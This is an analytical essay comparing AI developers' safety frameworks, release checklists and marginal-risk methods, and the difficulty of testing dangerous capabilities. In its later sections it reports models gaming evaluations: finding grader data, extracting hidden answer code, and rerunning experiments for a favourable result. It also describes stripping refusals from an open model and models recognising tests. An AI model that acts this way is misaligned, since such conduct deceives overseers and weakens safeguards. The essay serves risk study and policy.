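Anthropic sets its clearest minimum for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It promises to keep its classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, "at least as robust" as the first ones it deployed for this purpose. It also promises access controls, security measures and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. An engineer could attack the old and new classifiers with the same methods and compare the results, so readers with the same data should mostly agree on whether Anthropic has kept its promise about the classifiers. But this comparison wouldn't show whether the first classifiers were good enough.

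One OpenAI rule works as a strict tripwire. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any tracked category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anyone who agrees that a model is Critical and that no such standard exists must also agree that work stops. The rule is weak on how the halt ends, because OpenAI writes the standard itself and the rule sets no minimum for what it must include.

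Google DeepMind grades the protection of model weights on a scale of numbered security levels from RAND, an American research institute. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, and level 4 for models that can fully replace its AI research teams. The scale gives staff a common vocabulary, but the company follows RAND's goals and not its list of concrete measures. It may also accept a lower level if it judges that existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Two engineers can therefore agree that a model's protection is below 2+ and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

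Google DeepMind has no comparable scale for protections against misuse by customers. Its framework lists measures the company "may include", such as user verification and monitoring, and describes a process for choosing among them. Stelling and colleagues found the same imbalance across the industry, with companies specifying security measures more precisely than deployment measures. One likely reason is that computer security is an older field with existing levels that companies can adopt, while chatbot filters are new. The gap is a problem in release disputes because a company that opens a model to the public relies mainly on deployment measures.

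### How much remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. "Sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop short of reducing the risk as far as possible, but the phrase doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Suppose testers find one way through a filter after 300 hours of work. One reader might consider the risk sufficiently minimized because few terrorists have 300 hours and the skill to use them. Another might disagree because the first person to succeed can post the method online. Both readers accept the test result and have read the wording correctly.

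OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed to have dealt with this by setting stronger requirements for what sufficient minimisation means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". Its main complaint was that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the text "isn't much of a commitment". This is a complaint about determinacy, and a rule such as "no break in 500 hours of expert attack" would answer it. That rule would be arbitrary in the way a drinking age is, but the two readers of the filter test would no longer disagree about what was required.

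Google DeepMind's standard is an "acceptable level" of risk. A model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as posing an acceptable risk, so the framework probably settles most ordinary releases, at least for the dangers it lists. Once a model reaches a level, the definition becomes circular. At a misuse level, for example, the residual risk is acceptable if, among other things, the company assesses that its safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". The framework lists possible considerations without weighting them, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models already offer. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and refers to "balancing safety with innovation".

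Tarn's rule left open a dispute over supervised pilots, and the same framework settles part of it. Google DeepMind treats a small private release to trusted testers as low-risk and may skip the full capability assessment for it. Someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who decides, and what they must publish

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy or develop a model. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer can therefore settle a dispute between two employees about what "significantly" means, but another officer could settle it differently without breaking any rule. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent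 body that appoints some of the company's directors, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve it beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations" and can also accept residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it moves to outside customers. According to the post, the determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them.

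Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. In version 3.1, the company added a description of its governance, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called "thin", although it described the update as an improvement overall. An outsider cannot tell from the text whether a product executive or a safety committee would make the final decision.

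Anthropic's publication duties are more exact. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, note each redaction, and give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Outsiders can easily check whether the reports appear on time. About once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Google DeepMind makes a weaker commitment. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

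### Anthropic's move to an overall judgement

Anthropic's previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". It set required safeguards for each capability threshold. The acceptable level was already vague, but once the company had decided that a model was over a threshold, it knew which safeguards were required.

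Version 3, from February 2026, keeps a table of thresholds but changes what follows from them. For each threshold, Anthropic now recommends that any developer "make a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It no longer promises to meet these industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its firm duty is to write risk reports that assess the remaining risk from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover all its public models together and do not accompany each release, although a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis.

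An advantage of the change is that it lets an assessor consider the total risk. A model just under a threshold with weak safeguards may be worse than one just over it with strong safeguards. But the older question had a yes or no answer with a known consequence, and a critic could show that the company had got it wrong. It is much harder to show that an argument was not "strong". Anthropic concedes in the policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

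Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. To assess whether its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic set out eight main claims and graded many of them in words. One claim is that a severe hidden tendency to pursue the wrong goals, present across all of a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence and grades what each one shows: experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with deliberately bad training ("somewhat unlikely"), a review of the training the models received ("somewhat unlikely"), and direct assessment of their behaviour ("unlikely").

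How strong a case four moderate reasons make together depends on how independent they are. The combined case is much stronger than any single reason if each could fail only from a separate cause, but combining them adds less if a model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the report's limitations. The policy doesn't specify how to combine the four grades, so a reader could accept all of them and still reject the overall judgement of "very unlikely".

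Readers can also disagree about an argument but agree on its conclusion. According to a summary in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people accept the same result without sharing a theory. It is encouraging as long as the risk really is low, but when METR and Anthropic disagree about the result too, they will lack a shared method for resolving the disagreement.

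### What the studies of the wording found

METR compared twelve policies and recorded what they have in common, without grading them. It describes their shared purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level", the same phrase that Google DeepMind leaves undefined. Stelling and colleagues did assign grades, using criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

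These totals measure whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring took subjective judgement. They also finished before Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued the 2026 versions of their frameworks. The more useful figure is what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median.

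| Area | Best existing practice | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

In a narrower study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis, which sorts clauses by whether they demand, encourage, discourage or merely allow an action. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with highly dangerous capabilities. The second finding follows from his power to accept residual risk and does not predict what he will do. Almost any company policy gives somebody the final say, but this one is a problem because it gives so little indication of which risks he would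 be wrong to accept.

### The case for flexible wording

The drafters argue, with some force, that nobody yet knows enough to write exact rules. Anthropic reports that "a specific list of controls" proved too rigid when it tried to define the protections that future models will need. In 2024 it argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or raise alarms far below the level that matters. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

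Anthropic's history illustrates the risk of setting precise thresholds early. Its first policy required stronger protections as soon as a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not call for such protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further study. A defender will see this as a sensible correction of a premature rule, while a critic will say the company moved the threshold when it became inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish their changes and reasons. Anthropic did publish its reasons, so outsiders can at least debate their merits.

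Missing science seems to explain the low scores on analysis and evaluation better than those on governance. Even the best practices among the companies score only 39% on analysis and evaluation. On governance the best practices score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. A company can name the person who approves a release without any advance in biology or computer science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

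Uncertainty about the science is also a poor reason to let the developer be the only judge. Courts, not drivers, decide whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. Its current policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the automated research threshold leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

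## Checklists and marginal-risk questions for releasing a model

Frameworks with thresholds still leave a company to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other guides to releasing AI systems are lists of questions or recommended steps, and most don't claim that working through them determines whether to release.

### A fairness checklist written with its users

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) studied what people who build AI systems want from a checklist. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, more than half of them product managers, data scientists or machine-learning engineers. After a first round of interviews, they took a draft checklist to workshops, where participants suggested changes and marked which items their teams would find easy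 or hard.

Most participants said that fairness work in their companies depended on individuals who happened to notice a problem and were willing to slow their colleagues down. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. Participants hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns an ordinary part of the job and secure time for fairness work, which busy teams otherwise drop first. They also wanted the checklist items to come at points where their teams already paused.

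The participants mainly feared box-ticking. One recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. Some feared numerical targets because a team could hit the number without making its system fairer. Madaio and colleagues therefore left thresholds out of their checklist. Teams using it have to "define fairness criteria" and examine the trade-offs between benefits and harms for different groups, but they decide for themselves which criteria to choose and how to make the trade-offs.

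A checklist without thresholds is harder to game, but it can't stop a release. Participants described a stricter alternative from their work on accessibility, or whether disabled people can use a product. Their companies had clear accessibility checks. Teams at first released products that failed these checks, but later held such products back. Companies may find this harder to copy for fairness, where people disagree about what a product has to achieve.

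The study covers what practitioners expected from a checklist, but Madaio and colleagues had not yet tested whether using one changed any decision. Participants said that each team would have to adapt a general list to its own product, and they expected product managers to do most of the adapting. One participant observed that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. Product managers may therefore have the strongest reason to make the adapted questions easy to answer. Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined the adaptation of checklists in a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*.

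### Guidance sorted by type of release

In October 2023, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics, civil society groups and the media, published guidance for releasing foundation models. These are large general-purpose models on which others build applications. The guidance recommends different practices to providers depending on the model's capability and type of access. For example, it has separate versions for an "advanced" model with open weights and a "frontier" model with restricted access.

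Partnership on AI expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) after public comments. The guidance also covers companies that adapt a model, host it or build applications on it, with particular attention to open models. This matters because the original developer of an open model does not control what these companies do.

A checklist that groups practices by type of release suits a provider that already knows how it wants to release its model. A provider still deciding whether to publish the weights can compare the lists for open and restricted access to see what work each involves, but it still has to judge whether that work would make open release safe enough.

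### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The best-known set of questions about open release concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the analysis into six steps. One example they used is the use of open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

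1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and how. In this case, individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. The analyst describes the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for such images, and a single bot running on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. The analyst describes existing defences. Online platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals, but the software that makes them is widespread and runs on ordinary computers.
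4. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts then find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
5. The analyst asks how easily people could defend against the added risk. Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, but cracking down on versions tailored for abuse is.
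6. The analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. One is that people will go on misusing models already released, whatever protections future models have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here. They concluded that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that attackers had succeeded with open ones. In reaching that second conclusion, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI's Astra model neared the company's highest cybersecurity threshold in 2026, so an analyst would have to repeat the assessment before relying on the 2024 conclusion.

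Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. A study of biological weapons identified the threat clearly but did not examine how someone might carry out such an attack without AI, or compare the model's help with information already online. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with such gaps can still be right, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk.

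If the analysis is incomplete, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof, which the six steps don't assign. The analysis favours publishing the weights if critics must prove that the model adds risk, and holding them back if the developer must prove that it doesn't.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that theirs is not a complete framework for release decisions. It has no method for weighing the added benefits of openness against the added risks, or for counting what society loses when a company keeps a model closed. It also covers only known kinds of misuse. These limits make it similar to the principles of medical ethics, as Clouser and Gert saw them.

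### How the US government used the idea

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied marginal-risk analysis to national policy. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), considered the risks specific to open weights, not those AI poses in general. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of such weights.

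NTIA reached this conclusion without a measurement showing that the marginal risk was small. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well models will perform. The agency therefore recommended collecting better evidence, including the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. It also left open the option of restricting access later.

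NTIA's recommendation thus rests on a default that the government should monitor rather than restrict while the evidence is poor. Another agency could accept everything NTIA wrote about the evidence and still prefer to restrict the most capable models until the evidence improves. NTIA's default preserves the benefits that open models already provide, but people may have downloaded a dangerous model by the time the government has the evidence it wants.

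### The release of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Because anyone can retrain an open model, OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could train the model up to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

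*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

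For the first question, they compared these versions with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below High capability. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It performed about as well as o3 on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The hacking version scored below o3, and neither model could complete simulated attacks on a network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded the model had not reached High capability in either area.

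For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The biology version was generally the most capable, scoring about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. But on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model came close to it. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They had not given the rival models the same hostile training, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

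Outside experts also reviewed the method for the hostile training and advised OpenAI, which made the release decision itself. The model card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it did not.

| Question | What the tests showed | What OpenAI had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker remove the refusals? | Yes, almost entirely | Very little |
| Can an attacker reach High capability? | The retrained model was close to or below o3 | How strong an attacker to imagine, and where High begins |
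| Does the release advance open models? | It led on some biology tests, by small margins | Which models to compare, and how large a lead is significant |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Nothing directly | The level of risk, and how to weigh it against the benefits |

The first three rows depended heavily on evidence. If the retrained model had far outperformed o3 or solved the network attacks unaided, OpenAI would have found it much harder to defend the release. Better tests could reduce the remaining doubt, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that other tools might have drawn out more ability.

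OpenAI's definition of High still uses a 2021 baseline, whereas the second question compares gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. A model could help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did and still add almost nothing to what the open models of 2025 offer. Both comparisons would be accurate, but a company that cared only about the 2025 comparison would release a model that is dangerous by the 2021 baseline.

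A moving baseline can also permit a large total increase in risk. Suppose ten companies publish open models one after another, each scoring four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the highest score among open models has risen 40 points by the end. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too. An absolute limit would eventually stop the series, but somebody would have to decide where to set it.

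### Why publishing weights raises the stakes

Because nobody can recall copied weights, even a limited release can become a permanent public one. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company offered in 2023 only to researchers who accepted a licence, but whose weights quickly leaked. An attacker who keeps a copy can also apply training methods invented years after the developer's last safety test.

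This affects the choice of acceptable risk. Suppose that misuse will cause $10 million of harm a month if Tarn's tests have missed a serious ability. If Tarn hosts the model, it will notice the misuse and withdraw the model after two months, and the harm will total $20 million. If it publishes the weights, the copies will remain useful to attackers for three years, and the harm will total $360 million. The head of biosecurity puts the chance of such a miss at one in twenty, and the head of product puts it at one in a hundred.

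For a hosted model, the expected harm is $1 million on the head of biosecurity's estimate and $200,000 on the head of product's, so both would approve a release worth several million dollars to the public. Publishing the weights adds $17 million of expected harm on the first estimate and $3.4 million on the second. If open access is worth an extra $10 million, the head of biosecurity should oppose publishing the weights and the head of product should support it. Tarn's test scores will do little to settle the disagreement, which is about what the tests missed.

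Because an open release cannot be undone, some of its benefits also last. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments, while researchers with a copy of an open model can keep using it. Still, a company that withholds the weights now can publish them later. Waiting makes sense when the company expects to learn something important soon, and less sense when it has no plan to learn more.

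### Newer criteria for open weights

The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also compares a model with existing tools, but argues that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose improved reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still bypass its protections. Later training can weaken those protections further. Testing before release has also become harder because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

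The proposal bases scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the strongest closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This gives developers clearer instructions than a general request to consider marginal risk, but it introduces another moving baseline. Once the best closed models have dangerous abilities, which their developers may strictly control, an open model can be much less capable and still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. Monitoring after release can help people prepare defences and inform later decisions, but it can't reverse a release.

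### Finding the point of disagreement

Lists of questions make omissions easier to see. A reader who compares the gpt-oss tests with OpenAI's three risk categories will notice that the researchers did no hostile training for AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was far from High capability in that category and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. An outsider can dispute that reason, which would be difficult if OpenAI had published only an overall verdict.

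The questions also help people identify what they disagree about. Kapoor and colleagues think research on open models became contentious partly because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. Researchers who disagree about whether a model's biological advice adds anything to a web search can run a trial comparing the two.

Two critics of the gpt-oss release could likewise object for different reasons. One might think a lead of three to five points over DeepSeek's model is too large, and OpenAI would have to explain why it considers that lead insignificant. The other might reject another company's release as a baseline because she thinks DeepSeek should not have published its model either, and more precise scores would not resolve her objection.

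## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so it could assess gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. A developer whose new model outperforms every earlier one has to compare it with the threshold itself, and the results are often inconclusive.

### Ruling a capability in or out

Showing that a model lacks a capability usually takes a different test from showing that it has it. A model lacks the capability if it fails a test that any model with the capability would pass. Suppose a threshold concerns models that can guide a novice through growing a virus in a laboratory. Any such model should be able to answer exam questions about laboratory technique, so a model that fails the exam is below the threshold. A model that passes may still be a poor guide, just as a student who has memorized the textbook may still ruin samples.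 To show that a model has the capability, testers need a test that only a model with it could pass. Here, they would have to put novices in a laboratory with the model and count how many succeed.

Exams are inexpensive to run, and while models failed them, the results were enough to argue that the models were below the threshold. When a strong model passes, the developer loses that argument, but the pass does not show that the model is above the threshold.

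Both inferences can also be wrong. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools, or pass because it cheated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests and risks, gives examples of both. A bug had limited how much text some models could work with during tests, so Anthropic re-tested an earlier model. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader was using and trained its forecasts on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores.

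METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a similar weakness at the top of its range. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. It estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

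In June 2026, METR obtained three very different time horizons for a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results:

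| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |

METR did not consider any of these a "robust measurement". The best way to score the attempts depends partly on the threshold. Copying an answer doesn't show that a model can write the program, but it does show some skill at getting round restrictions, which matters if the threshold concerns escape from human control.

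METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold requires AI research to become several times faster, and METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Rough evidence can be enough when a model is far from a threshold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so it gives readers less assurance than a fully independent report would.

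### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) gave inconclusive tests as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

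Biology was Anthropic's main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

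Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which settled its own decision. But the company acknowledged that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to do the same. A competitor could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and reasonably decide that it did not justify the expense of the safeguards.

The tests of Mythos Preview two months later illustrate this ambiguity. For each test, Anthropic set in advance the level at which it would consider a result notable. Five of the tests relate to its threshold for known biological weapons, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background.

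| Test | Notable level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 0.221 | 0.574 |
| Experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | Median of 2 |
| DNA designs meant to get past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order | Usable designs that evade at least one screening method for all 10 pathogens (lower concern), or every method for at least one (higher concern) | Designs were usable or evaded screening, but not reliably both |
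| Virus protocols that biologists wrote with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 | 4.3 errors |

The model reached the notable level on the first three tests. It did worse than two earlier models on the DNA designs, and it missed the notable level on the protocols, where a single critical error would ruin the procedure. The biologists who wrote the protocols also had PhD-level training, far more than the people the threshold describes, and Anthropic noted that even a perfect written protocol would be hard to carry out. The company concluded that it is "hard to be confident" whether the model passes the threshold. It applied safeguards anyway, so it did not need an answer to decide how to protect the model.

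For the threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic had almost no useful tests left. It had relied on a set of research tasks to rule the capability out, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview did so well that the set "no longer provides evidence" that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic turned to other evidence:

- It surveyed 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software.
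- It combined many test scores into an index and found that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the recent period.
- It interviewed the people behind the recent gains, who said that AI tools had not helped much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public.

The central finding was that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this "qualitative judgment" by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that its capability assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement.

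Judgement of this kind still has a factual basis. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures in real work, including one where it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. Staff who see such failures every day have learned something that a benchmark might miss. But Anthropic had no test that could show whether the officer had given these failures the right weight. The problem has persisted with later models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that models' AI R&D-relevant capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

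Better tests could not have settled whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, because the wording did not match what the company meant. Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" many models already give "significant help" to skilled weapon makers, by making people more productive in general. It had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably change the wording.

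### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices with biological work is to have them try it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

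The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

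Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cited the trial as proof of safety would be treating the failure to find a difference as evidence that there was none.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, just short of a statistically significant difference. The difference became significant when the analysts left out people who had missed too many sessions, so this finding, like Sol's time horizon, depended on a scoring rule. The group with models also got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as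 more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

The researchers warn against using these figures as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and more practised users might get more out of them. Two new models also came out during the trial, and others followed before publication, which is the difficulty Anthropic had described.

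### One interval and three decisions

Suppose Tarn treats the pooled estimate as evidence about its own model, and its threshold is again a doubling of novices' success. Hong and colleagues did not propose this threshold. The estimate's interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true ratio could be above or below the threshold of 2.

Tarn can estimate the chance of a crossing at about 13% by assuming that the ratio follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The ends of the 95% interval, 0.74 and 2.62, have natural logarithms of −0.30 and 0.96. The centre of the curve is halfway between them at 0.33, a ratio of 1.39. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.32. The threshold of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the centre, and about 13% of the curve lies beyond it. As a check, the same curve gives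 an 84.8% chance that the model helps at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues calculated.

Three reasonable rules turn this 13% into different decisions.

1. Tarn adds safeguards only if it is 95% certain that the model is over the threshold. It adds none.
2. Tarn adds safeguards unless it is 95% certain that the model is below the threshold. The chance of a crossing would have to be under 5%, so it adds them.
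3. Tarn multiplies the chance of a crossing by the loss it would cause, and adds safeguards if the result exceeds their cost. It adds them if the loss would be more than about 7.6 times the cost. If safeguards cost $10 million, a possible loss of $50 million does not justify them, because the expected loss is only $6.5 million. A possible loss of $200 million does, because the expected loss is $26 million.

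The position of the threshold matters too:

| Threshold for the success ratio | Chance that the model is over it | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3: add safeguards if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | No safeguards | Safeguards | 2.4 times their cost |
| 2 | 13% | No safeguards | Safeguards | 7.6 times their cost |
| 3 | 0.9% | No safeguards | No safeguards | 115 times their cost |

The first two rules agree only at a threshold of 3, which is outside the interval. Under the third rule, even a 0.9% chance would justify $10 million of safeguards if the loss could exceed $1.15 billion. Estimates of the harm from a serious biological attack can easily exceed that.

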